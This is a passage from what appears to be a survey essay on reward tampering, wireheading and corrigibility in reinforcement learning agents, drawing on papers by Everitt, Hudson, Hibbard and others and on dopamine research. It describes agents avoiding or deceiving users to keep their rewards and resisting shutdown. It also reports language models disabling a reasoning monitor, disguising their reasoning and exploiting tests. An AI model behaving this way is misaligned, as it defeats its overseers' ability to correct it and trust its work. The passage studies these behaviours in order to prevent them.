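One assumption behind these results is that the reward program is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose instead that another agent can read the program and will give a diamond only to partners whose programs reward cooperation. The first agent could then get a diamond by rewriting its program to reward cooperation, which may be worthwhile even by the old program's standard.

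The program must also be state-based, meaning that its scores depend on the state of the world and not on the program's own future settings. If the present program gave extra reward for every step on which the diamond setting was +1, the agent would switch the setting to +1 to get that reward, and it would still be following its present program.

For the TI-considering agent, the program must also be uninformative about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change a setting to learn something from the user's reaction. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption if it plans as though its future self will never look at the settings.

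### Agents that expect to be corrected

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but can't prepare for them. It sets off to gather rocks even if the user is certain to change its reward program on the next step. Everitt and colleagues discuss a design that can prepare, the counterfactual reward function, which Armstrong and others have also studied. The agent works out what its reward program would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and uses that program to score what it actually does.

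In the grid, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that under this policy the program would come to reward diamonds and penalise rocks. To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states that the plan will lead to, works out the programs $\tilde\Theta_t$ that the harmless policy would have produced, and adds up $R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$. Avoiding the user, flattering them or feeding them false reports no longer helps the agent to keep its rocks, because what it does now can't change what would have happened under the harmless policy.

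The agent may still want information about the counterfactual program. Seeking this information is usually welcome because it amounts to learning the task, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could also get it by forcefully interrogating the user.

The design needs the user's behaviour to follow stable rules that the agent can learn and that hold in both the actual and the imagined world. Even then, the agent can discard a good correction. Suppose the agent starts delivering cracked diamonds, and the user, who had never thought about cracks, changes the program to exclude them. Under the harmless policy, the agent would have stood beside the user and delivered nothing, so the user would never have made this change. The agent therefore ignores it. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent could be TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself,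 which would let the user replace that process with one that returns the current program.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a more direct approach to the same difficulty. "Corrigible" is the usual word for an agent that has no incentive to resist changes its designers make through an agreed channel. Hudson first gives the agent the ability to refuse any such change at no cost, and then rewards it as though it had refused, with a small bonus for accepting:

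$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta i.$$

Here $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts changes while taking action $a$ and 0 if it refuses them. $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the total discounted reward the agent would expect under the original goal $G$ if it took action $a$ and refused changes, and $\delta$ is the bonus. The agent cares only about the reward for its present action, so it has no reason to prefer one later goal over another.

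Hudson's example is an agent that must cross a tile to reach a target. The tile sometimes triggers a request to shut down, and a button off to one side disables these requests. Suppose going straight to the target and refusing to shut down is worth 10. Pressing the button first takes time, so that route is worth 9 whether or not the agent would have accepted a request. Going straight and accepting is worth 5, because the agent often gets shut down on the way. Under the original goal, the agent goes straight and refuses. If the designers forbid refusal, the agent presses the button, since 9 is more than 5. With the transformed reward and a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting is worth 10.1, going straight and refusing is worth 10, and pressing the button and accepting is worth 9.1, so the agent goes straight and lets people shut it down.

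The timing of the reward also protects against tampering. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with the reward process through that action can't change the reward. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to tamper even for an agent that has come to value the reward itself, as long as the agent stays as short-sighted as before and the effects of an action don't depend on the agent's goal.

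Hudson tested the idea in two small grids and on three language models. In one grid, the agent could disable two sorts of shutdown tile, only one of which was an official channel. The intended behaviour was to disable only the unofficial tile. The transformed goal usually produced this behaviour, and the alternatives almost never did. The language models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to exploit the tests. When prompted simply to pass the tests and informed that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When prompted with the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

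The models still tried to exploit the tests 92% of the time. The transformation keeps the original goal, which was to pass the tests. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it doesn't show that training would instil a transformed goal.

### Learning from a reward that one would have rejected

These designs govern how an agent plans. But most agents also learn from the rewards they receive, and an agent that happens to find a way to tamper may learn to repeat it, even if it would have rejected the plan in advance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea of judging by present standards to this learning.

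Their agent keeps a learned model of the reward, $\hat R$, alongside its estimates $\hat Q$ of the value of each action in each state. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while on its stored experience plus the new event, and the other trains on the stored experience alone. The agent then runs both resulting policies for $n$ steps and scores them with its present, frozen estimates:

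$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} g^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + g^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n).$$

If learning from the new event leads to a lower score, the agent discards the event and never learns from it.

One of the tests uses a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. An ordinary learner discovers the switch and fills the goal area with rocks. The filtering agent has already learned from a version without the switch that rocks are bad. It predicts that learning from the reward of 10 would make it push rocks, gives that future a low score and discards the event. Across seven tasks, four in grids and three with simulated robots, it did about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward.

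The comparison has to extend well into future training. A variant that compared the policy before and after a single update was unreliable, because by the time the policy changed, the agent's estimates already favoured the tampering. Looking ahead made training on the simulated robots take between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long.

A simpler method worked nearly as well on most tasks. The researchers froze the reward model after its initial training and let the agent learn from the model's predictions without the filter. This matched the agent trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. It failed badly in a grid where the agent loses reward for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. The frozen model contained errors there, and nine out of ten runs scored below the worst run of the agent trained on the intended reward. The filter therefore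 matters most when the initial reward model is incomplete.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the score of every relevant policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the agent will reject any event that would lower its true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$. In the grids, $g$ is 0.95 and $n$ is usually 30. If the reward model is never wrong by more than 0.01 and the value estimates by more than 0.1, their formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.18, so the guarantee covers only losses above about 0.36. The real margin is probably smaller, since the two copies share many of the same errors. But the formula uses the largest error in any state, including states the agent has never visited, and tampering is likely to lead to such states.

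### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Freezing the reward program doesn't solve the problem of Tim's picture of a diamond. The program in his grid is already correct, and any version that uses only the camera's output will give him a reward of 1 for the picture. The agent needs to judge its plans by something other than what the camera will show.

Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the state of that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and this belief satisfies him in a way that a film of contented dogs would not. In the grid's notation, the agent scores its plans with $R(B_t;\Theta_k)$, where $B_t$ is its belief about the world at time $t$.

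Delia's plan and Tim's plan now get different scores, although the camera would show one diamond either way. An agent considering Tim's plan predicts that it will believe the goal area is empty, because it will know it taped the picture there itself. So that plan scores 0, and pushing in the real diamond scores 1.

An agent that scores its beliefs also has a reason to keep its observations accurate. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a variable that is either true or false and takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value, and it can overwrite its own observations, as with the delusion box. If it watches the variable, it is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it overwrites its observations, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so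 it keeps watching. Hibbard notes an exception for a world without chance. There, an agent with an accurate model can work out what is happening without looking, so it neither gains nor loses by deceiving itself.

The design removes a motive for the agent to deceive itself, but it doesn't make the agent hard to deceive. If someone else tapes the picture to the lens while the agent isn't looking, the agent will believe the diamond is there and count it.

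The reward program must also be able to interpret the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that still read the numbers the old way would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent that foresaw this might try to prevent its model from being retrained, or make sure that the reward program changed with it. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive as long as the reward program stays fixed and the model is private, but its reward program could still misread the beliefs.

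Rewards computed from the whole record of actions and observations avoid the problem of interpretation, because the record plainly shows Tim's visit to the tile with the pictures. A belief can't contain more information than the record it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can. Beliefs, however, are shorter and contain what the agent uses to plan. Both kinds of reward fail if the observations never reveal how the task is going. If the diamond were in a sealed box, and nothing the agent could see depended on whether the box was full, an agent that had lost the diamond might have the same record as one that had kept it.

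Belief-based rewards protect only the input to the program. To protect the program as well, Everitt and colleagues combine them with TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimisation, which is why the score above uses $\Theta_k$.

### A correct goal and a world model that contains it

An agent that judges outcomes by its present goal will pursue a mistaken goal as carefully as a correct one. Opryshko and colleagues' filter can't block behaviour that the agent already values. In CoastRunners, for example, it would let an agent that has learned to value the boosts along the course collect them forever. The filter also relies on a goal learned from experience that contains no tampering. Without such experience, it did no better than the ordinary learner in one grid, whereas 300 training steps in a safe version of that grid were enough for every run to succeed. Designers can make a safe version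 of a grid by deleting a switch, but they may not know what to remove from an office or a hospital.

The agent's model of the world has to meet a similar requirement. In another of the seven tasks, an agent waters tomatoes, and standing in a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The filter worked there only because the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. They tried a learned model in only one task, which involved moving a box and had no misleading observations. The tomato experiment shows that an agent with an accurate model can reject misleading observations, but not how the agent could learn such a model from them.

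In principle, training a model to predict observations can favor keeping track of what is real. In the grid with the vulnerable camera, a fifth picture makes all the others fall off, and the agent can then see the diamond again. To predict that observation, the model has to keep track of where the diamond is. If the pictures stayed up permanently, the diamond's position might not affect any later observation, and the model could stop tracking it without making worse predictions.

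Designers also have to connect the goal to the right part of the model. Hibbard proposes that they describe what they care about, for example in words or images, and let the agent find the part of its model that fits. If utility is 1 whenever John Smith is healthy, the agent has to identify both John Smith and his health. Hibbard admits that a description may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. The same difficulty arises in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how a neural network might learn to care for others. In its small, finite world, training scores the recipient's actual state, and the tests include a falsified report and a hidden observation. A language model would first have to work out from a conversation who needs what, and the paper leaves open whether large models form such a description internally.

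In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) answers the worry about inaccurate models by saying that they cause much simpler failures than wireheading. In his example, he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Mistakes like that are usually easy to notice, and designers can correct them. But a model that is accurate about everything the agent needs to move around, and wrong only about whether a picture counts as a diamond, would produce a competent agent that gets a full score while the goal area is empty.

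## Treating reward as evidence of value

An agent that judges plans by their outcomes needs to know which outcomes are good. Designers often use reward because they can't write this down. A possible compromise is to keep the reward but have the agent treat it as evidence about which outcomes are valuable, and pursue those outcomes instead of the reward.

Textbook reinforcement learning treats reward as constituting value. A state is good for the agent because of the reward it brings, now or later, and there is no separate value that the reward could get wrong. The "reward hypothesis" extends this to all goals and purposes, which it describes as maximising the expected sum of "a received scalar signal". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it outright. On the evidential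 reading, reward is evidence of a value that exists independently of it, so a reward can be mistaken.

### What a signal is worth as evidence

Suppose an agent has tried to push a diamond into the goal area and can't see whether it succeeded. It gives success a probability of 0.5. The reward signal appears with probability 0.9 if the diamond is there and 0.1 if it isn't. When the signal appears, Bayes' rule gives

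$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{signal}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

Now suppose the agent has taped a picture of a diamond to the lens, so that the signal appears whether or not the diamond is there. Both probabilities are 1, and the same rule gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.5.$$

If the agent knows that a picture is taped over the lens, it receives the same signal but learns nothing from it about whether it succeeded. A signal is evidence of success only if it is more likely after success than after failure, and with the picture in place it is equally likely after both. If the agent only suspects that there is a picture, the signal is still evidence of success, but weaker than it would be with a clear lens.

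| What the agent believes about the lens | Chance of a signal after success | Chance of a signal after failure | Belief in success after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is clear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| There is a 20% chance of a picture on it | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| There is certainly a picture on it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If someone else has taped the camera and the agent doesn't suspect it, the agent reasons as in the first row and reaches a belief in success of 0.9. It has reasoned correctly from the wrong likelihoods. More readings make the error worse, because if the agent treats five of them as independent, its belief rises to 0.99998, although the diamond may never have moved.

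An agent that reasons this way also has a motive to leave the camera alone. Suppose a delivered diamond is worth 1, and the agent can go back and make certain of the delivery, which reduces the total by 0.2. With a clear lens, the agent stops if it gets a signal, for an expected value of 0.9, and goes back if it doesn't, for 0.8. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 0.85. With a picture taped over the lens, the agent knows no more than before, so its best choice is always to go back, for 0.8, which is 0.05 less than with a clear lens.

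### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that uses reward to learn a utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the world. The agent starts with a set of candidate functions and a probability for each. A judge who knows the true function looks at the state and issues the correct reward, but the agent's sensor may alter that reward before the agent receives it.

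Learning about value from reward is not enough to prevent tampering. Everitt and Hutter's agent updates its beliefs as if every reward equalled the state's true utility, so after a reward of $r$ it keeps only the candidate utility functions that assign $r$ to the present state. Its estimate of that state's utility is then exactly $r$. If it picks actions to make this estimate high, it behaves just like a standard agent that maximises reward.

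They illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The agent has two candidate utility functions, and both assign 0 to the neutral position. The correct one, which has a probability of 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, while the other, with a probability of 1/3, assigns 1. The agent can lose deliberately and fix its sensor at 1. Because that reading is inconsistent with the correct function, the agent expects to end up certain that losing is good and that it has achieved a utility of 1, which is more than the 0 it would get from the neutral position. The agent thus tampers with the evidence about its goal so that it ends up with an easier goal.

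To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter compare two predictions that the agent can make about its reward in a state $s$. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will observe the reward $r$, given everything it knows, including the condition of its sensor. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability of $r$ if the reward is honest, given its uncertainty about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if

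$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. After an honest loss, both predictions give probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. With the sensor fixed at 1, $B$ gives that reward probability 1 while $C$ still gives it 1/3, so the constraint forbids the action. An honest loss has an expected utility of $2/3 \times (-1) + 1/3 \times 1 = -1/3$, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

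The constraint still lets the agent learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this learning to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing some should. In the chess example, losing without tampering with the sensor would leave the agent certain of the second function 1/3 of the time and of the first 2/3 of the time, so its average belief in the second would stay at 1/3. Tampering with the sensor is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

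Their main theorem is that, under the constraint, the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the prior probability of the utility function $u$. The reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by inflating it. Designers could build an agent to maximise this sum directly, but over many steps its goal would change whenever it learned something. It would then have a motive to stop itself learning, like the TI-considering agent that walks around the user.

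In a small test with 20 states, ten candidate functions and rewards from −3 to 3, a standard agent always moved to a state where its sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only among permitted actions, and under most settings none of these involved tampering.

With this design, nobody has to list the ways a sensor can be broken. But the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and $B$ and $C$ must agree whenever the sensor is working. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving $C$ from $B$ in a few states that the designers know to be honest, and two such states were enough in the test. They leave open how well the result holds when the two predictions match only approximately, which is the most one could expect from a large learned model. The constraint also permits some tampering. Both functions give the neutral position 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 there passes.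 The agent has no reason to cause this, but it might do so by accident.

### Learning the intended reward directly

Everitt and colleagues discuss direct learning as another protection against reward function tampering. It needs no implemented reward program, at least in theory. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$ without knowing $\Theta_*$, and treats whatever the user provides, such as ratings, demonstrations or instructions, as data about $\Theta_*$.

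The agent can't change $\Theta_*$, because the designers' intent is not a setting in the grid. It can change the data, but false data would make it worse at pursuing $\Theta_*$. Everitt and colleagues show that its only motive for influencing the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. This holds if the data have no direct effect on the world or on the reward, and if the intended reward carries no information about how the world works.

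In the grid with the special tiles, suppose the agent thinks the designers are equally likely to want diamonds but not rocks, or rocks but not diamonds. Either object then has an expected reward of 0. If the agent knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, it goes to the user first and then gathers diamonds. Unlike the TI-ignoring agent, it would cross the whole grid to find the user. If the grid also had an unreliable source of corrections, visiting that source would not change the direct learner's estimate.

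*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* separates reward from observation even further. The agent never perceives its reward, but it can estimate the reward at any moment by running an experiment, which may take significant resources.

### A hidden parameter that fixes value

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, reaches a similar position by asking what reward corresponds to in people and animals. Reward drives learning from the start, so it has to be simple enough for an inborn signal to carry. It is also meant to be what the agent ultimately aims at. If reward consists of inborn responses to things such as food and sex, then science and love are only means to more of these responses, and the best life is spent pressing a button that produces them. If reward is instead the achievement of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, it is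 unclear how people could have learned those goals, since learning already requires a target.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that the reward signal and the target are different things. He compares reward to vision, where light on the retina updates a person's estimate of an object's distance, not of the light itself. Similarly, a reward signal updates an estimate of what he calls basic value. Other information can update that estimate too. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward.

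In the formal version, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. The agent never observes the true value $\theta^*$. After each move it receives an observation $o$, whose probability depends on the move and on $\theta$, and it updates its beliefs about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule. If its model is right and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its estimates converge on the true values. The standard decision process is the special case in which the observation and the basic value are the same.

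An agent doesn't need Bayes' rule to learn in this way. It can use the observation $o$ as the reward in the ordinary prediction error, and in a small world that it explores fully, its estimates will still converge if

$$\mathbb{E}[o \mid s,a,s'] = u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s').$$

So the signal may be noisy but must be right on average. If a meal has a basic value of 1 and produces a signal of 0.5 or 1.5 equally often, the estimate settles near 1. In De Font-Reaulx's example of a signal that fails this condition, healthy eating is the true value and sugar is the signal. If a snack has a basic value of 0.2 but its sweetness produces signals that average 1.5, the estimate settles near 1.5, and eating more of the snack won't correct it.

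He argues that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because wireheading would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own target. It could disregard a signal that it knew to be manufactured, much as people disregard an optical illusion once they understand it. The simpler learning rule can't do this, and gives Delia and Tim identical updates even if we call their signals evidence. To discount the picture, Tim has to use what he knows about the camera when he updates.

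### Human values behind a screen

In two online essays, Wentworth and Lorell apply the idea that reward is evidence of value to human values, and they describe Everitt and Hutter's design as an idealised version of their own model. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) distinguishes learning from learning about something. Any system whose behaviour adapts to its surroundings learns, but learning about something requires a representation of it that can be accurate or inaccurate. Wentworth and Lorell think people learn about their own values, with reward as the evidence.

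*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* treats rewards as evidence about a person's values, which it describes as whatever consistent valuation best explains the rewards that the brain receives. It compares these values to a computer-generated object on television. No such object exists anywhere, but a viewer can still discover a scratch on it and correctly predict that the scratch will be there later. The object is real to the extent that it gives a compact explanation of the pictures. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this account of values is partly an empirical claim, since a person's rewards might have no such explanation.

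If half of a television screen turns blue, the viewer concludes that the television is broken rather than that half the object on screen has become a blue square, because televisions often break that way. Wentworth and Lorell think that people treat a drug rush similarly. They know that drugs interfere with reward, so they attribute the rush to the drug rather than to a change in their values. This is the last row of the table above, with a drug in place of the tape.

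Byrnes objects that some people say they like the drug. In his view, whether someone calls the rush an intrusion or a desire depends on whether the idea of themselves pursuing the drug appeals to them. A person can also change how they see the same signal. Someone who has taken an allergy pill may at first blame it for making them tired, and later give up on their work because they just want to sleep. This is a strong objection to the claim that people generally discount signals they know to be artificial, but it doesn't settle whether they would be right to do so.

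### Electrodes, drugs and dopamine

Experiments on animals can show how brains respond to reward signals when there is no actual reward. Most of these experiments concern dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) describes monkey recordings that Schultz, Dayan and Montague published in 1997. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine cells they recorded behaved like the prediction error $d$, firing more after an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and at their usual rate when a reward was fully expected.

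In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a button. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats became addicted and neglected food and sleep. Redish (2021) reports in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that people also activated such electrodes, and that the most reinforcing stimulation was not always the most pleasant.

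The rat experiments are consistent with the evidential reading. A rat knows nothing about electrodes, so, like the agent whose camera someone else has taped, it has no reason to suspect the signal and should be misled by it. The human cases are harder to explain, because a patient presumably knows about the electrode. But the patient may like the feeling, or may press the button without thinking that anything good has happened. The second explanation is plausible because a stimulus can reinforce behavior without being pleasant.

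Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) offers a mathematical model of how drugs exploit the prediction error. Normally $d$ shrinks to zero as the agent learns to expect a reward, and learning stops. Redish assumes that cocaine adds a burst of dopamine, $D$, that no expectation can cancel. If $d_0$ is the ordinary prediction error, the error after taking the drug is

$$d = \max(d_0 + D,\; D).$$

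This prediction error is never less than $D$, so the estimated value of whatever leads to the drug keeps rising. Redish's simulations use a drug with an ordinary reward of 1 and a $D$ of 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, each dose adds at least 0.0025 to the estimate. Once the estimate reaches 1, an ordinary reward of 1 would leave it there, but 400 more doses of the drug would raise it to 2.

In the simulations, the agent chose the drug more often as it gained experience, though a large enough alternative reward could still compete. As costs rose, its choices of the drug fell only about half as steeply as its choices of a natural reward. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the behaviour was similar.

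Under the model, an effect called blocking should not occur when the reward is cocaine. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then presents a light with the tone before the same food, the animal learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. With cocaine the error should always be positive, so the animal should learn about the light as well.

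*Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this. Rats first learned to associate one stimulus with cocaine, and then received cocaine with that stimulus and a new one together. Contrary to the prediction, the familiar stimulus blocked learning about the new one. At least in this experiment, cocaine did not remain surprising once the rats had learned to expect it.

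The rats learned that the first stimulus went with cocaine. They failed to learn about the second because they already expected the drug, and they would have done the same with food. The result therefore gives no evidence that the brain discounts a reward for being artificial.

*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) gives another reason to doubt that the drug's signal always outweighs other rewards. When each new reward required more work than the last, rats worked harder for cocaine than for sweetened water. Adding a ten-minute pause after each reward, long enough for the drug's stimulant effect to wear off, reduced their effort for cocaine to about the level for sweetened water. The drug had apparently made the rats more energetic, so their effort overstated how much they valued it. This result also doesn't show whether they could recognise the drug's reward as artificial.

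Steinberg and colleagues (2013) produced a prediction error directly by activating dopamine cells. As *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains, researchers can use a virus to make these cells respond to light, then switch them on at a chosen moment. The experiment used the blocking procedure, which presents a new cue alongside one that already predicts a reward. According to *The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning*, activating the cells when the reward arrived made the animals learn about the new cue, which they would normally have ignored. In a later experiment with monkeys, described in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, one picture was followed by juice and dopamine stimulation and another by juice alone. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the first picture.

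The learning process in these animals seems to have responded to an artificial error as it would to a real one, but it is less clear what the animals learned. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine cells while the rats learned which events followed which. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, whether or not it was rewarding, and the cues didn't gain value of their own. If that also happened in Steinberg's experiment, the stimulation may have taught the animals, correctly, that the new cue predicted the reward.

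None of these experiments shows a brain discounting a reward because it is artificial, but they don't rule this out, because the researchers never varied whether an animal could tell where its reward came from. That would be hard to do with a rat, since any cue that marks a reward as artificial also makes it easier to predict, and expectation alone reduces learning. People can say what they know, and Redish notes that addicts often keep using a drug while saying they want to stop. He attributes this to several decision-making systems in the brain that compete to control behaviour. One system might then disregard the drug's signal while another has already learned from it.

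### Who supplies the likelihoods

The camera example assumed the figures 0.9 and 0.1, and its result depended on them. An agent can't learn these figures from experience, because it would need to compare the signal with the true value, which it never sees. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designers of a direct learner therefore have to specify how the user's data depend on the intended reward.

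One proposal is to assume that the user is approximately rational and chooses better options more often than worse ones. This is reasonable for honest data, but it doesn't hold for data that the agent has altered. If the designers instead tell the agent that a user's correction is no more likely to be right than wrong, the agent will ignore even a user who is always right. The counterfactual reward function avoids this difficulty because an agent can learn from observation how a user's behaviour changes a reward program.

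The likelihoods also affect what the agent comes to value. Suppose Tim gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that diamonds are valuable and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the signal itself is. While the camera works, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so their probabilities don't change. Then he tapes a picture to the lens and receives a reward of 1 with no diamond in the goal area. If his likelihoods assume the camera is accurate, the diamond hypothesis predicted 0 and is now refuted, as in Cohen's test with the sheet of paper. If they account for the picture, both hypotheses predicted 1, and he still gives the diamond hypothesis a probability of 0.9.

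Allowing for tampering protects the right hypothesis, but no reward ever supports it over the wrong one, and the 0.9 came from the designers. In the grid with the vulnerable camera, Tim can get a reward of 4 per step by filling his view with fakes, or 1 by delivering the real diamond. If he values the signal with probability $p$ and diamonds otherwise, faking is worth $4p$ and delivering is worth 1 on either hypothesis. So he will tamper if $p$ is greater than 0.25, even though he treats reward purely as evidence. Everitt and Hutter recognise that some candidate utility functions assign value directly to a faked signal and fit every reward the agent could observe. They suggest excluding these functions or giving them too little weight to affect any decision.

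Treating reward as evidence of value leaves designers with less to specify, because they can give a range of possible goals and let uncorrupted rewards narrow it down. But they still have to rule out the possibility that the signal itself is the goal, and specify what an altered signal looks like. An agent could treat whether its reward channel is corrupted as another unknown, but it would then need some other source of information to resolve it.

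### What value is if no signal constitutes it

In the grid, the hidden value is what the designers want. People have no designers, so it is less obvious what their rewards could be evidence of. De Font-Reaulx says his account does not require objective values. On this account, basic value is a quantity that the mind represents, defined by its effect on motivation. The more of it an option seems to have, the more strongly the person pursues that option. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of holiness, even if nothing in the world is holy.

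This explains Kurt's motivation but not what would make his estimates accurate, which de Font-Reaulx treats as a separate question. That question matters for tampering because a signal can mislead Kurt about holiness only if there is some fact about holiness. If there isn't, a drug that makes everything seem holy doesn't obviously give him false evidence. Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that we can't simply identify people's values with the brain's representations of reward or expected value. If she is right, examining the brain's value estimates won't fully explain what makes them accurate.

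Wentworth and Lorell do supply a fact, namely which valuation best explains a person's rewards. One commenter mentions rats that dislike salt until they run short of it. Their rewards from salt change, but a constant preference for a healthy salt balance can explain both the dislike and the later craving. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, values have changed only if two valuations explain the rewards better than one. They give ageing and pregnancy as examples, since the body then sends consistently different rewards over a long period.

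A permanent electrode would do that too. After a day, the best explanation of the rewards is that the person's values are unchanged and the signal is faulty. After twenty years, most of the person's rewards would fit new values that made pressing the button good, and anyone using this account would have to decide whether the signal was still faulty or the person now valued the button. Knowing that electrodes interfere with reward favours the first answer. But growing up also changes a person's rewards. Another commenter describes a child whose peers prize hard work and who comes to feel good about doing dutiful chores, while the same child in another family might have learned to love puzzles. Most people wouldn't call that upbringing a fault in the signal, and it isn't obvious from the rewards alone why the electrode is different.

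## Detecting tampering when the readings are the same

To detect tampering, the judge (the person or program that decides how to treat a reward) needs some observable difference between tampered and honest rewards, such as the picture on Tim's lens. If Tim has taken the picture down, nobody kept a record, and both goal areas are now empty, the judge has to treat his reward and Delia's alike. Suppose 20% of the rewards of 1 come from tampering and the judge can't tell which. However carefully the judge analyzes the same data, the best estimate for each reward is then 0.8, which is too low for every honest reward and too high for every tampered one.

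### Learning from observed reward alone

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied what an agent can learn if it sees only its observed reward. In their model, a corrupt reward MDP, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The corruption function $C_s$ can be different in every state. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, while in a room with a working sensor it changes nothing. The model also covers reward gaming, as in CoastRunners, because it only requires that the observed and true rewards differ.

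If the reward signal could be corrupted in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both for showering and for baking cakes. In one possible world, baking is really worth 1 and showering 0. In another, the reverse is true. The robot's observations are the same in both. If it spends 70% of its time baking, its true reward averages 0.7 in the first world and 0.3 in the second. The two averages always add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the robot gets no more than half of what an informed agent would get. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows which world it is in. The general theorem is that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

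Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and making high true rewards common. Even so, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, and so can one that treats observed reward as evidence of true reward, like the agent in the Bayesian example. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the average regret of either agent can reach 0.99 per step. Even after visiting every state, the second agent can't tell which ones are corrupt. It then settles on whichever observed reward best indicates a high true reward, and a corrupt state may have exactly that observed reward.

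An agent can limit its loss without detecting corrupt rewards by choosing at random. A "quantilising" agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the threshold is about 0.97, its average regret is at most 0.06. This depends on high-reward states being much more common than corrupt ones. The robot might still pick the shower and stay there without detecting that the reward is corrupt.

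### Reports from elsewhere

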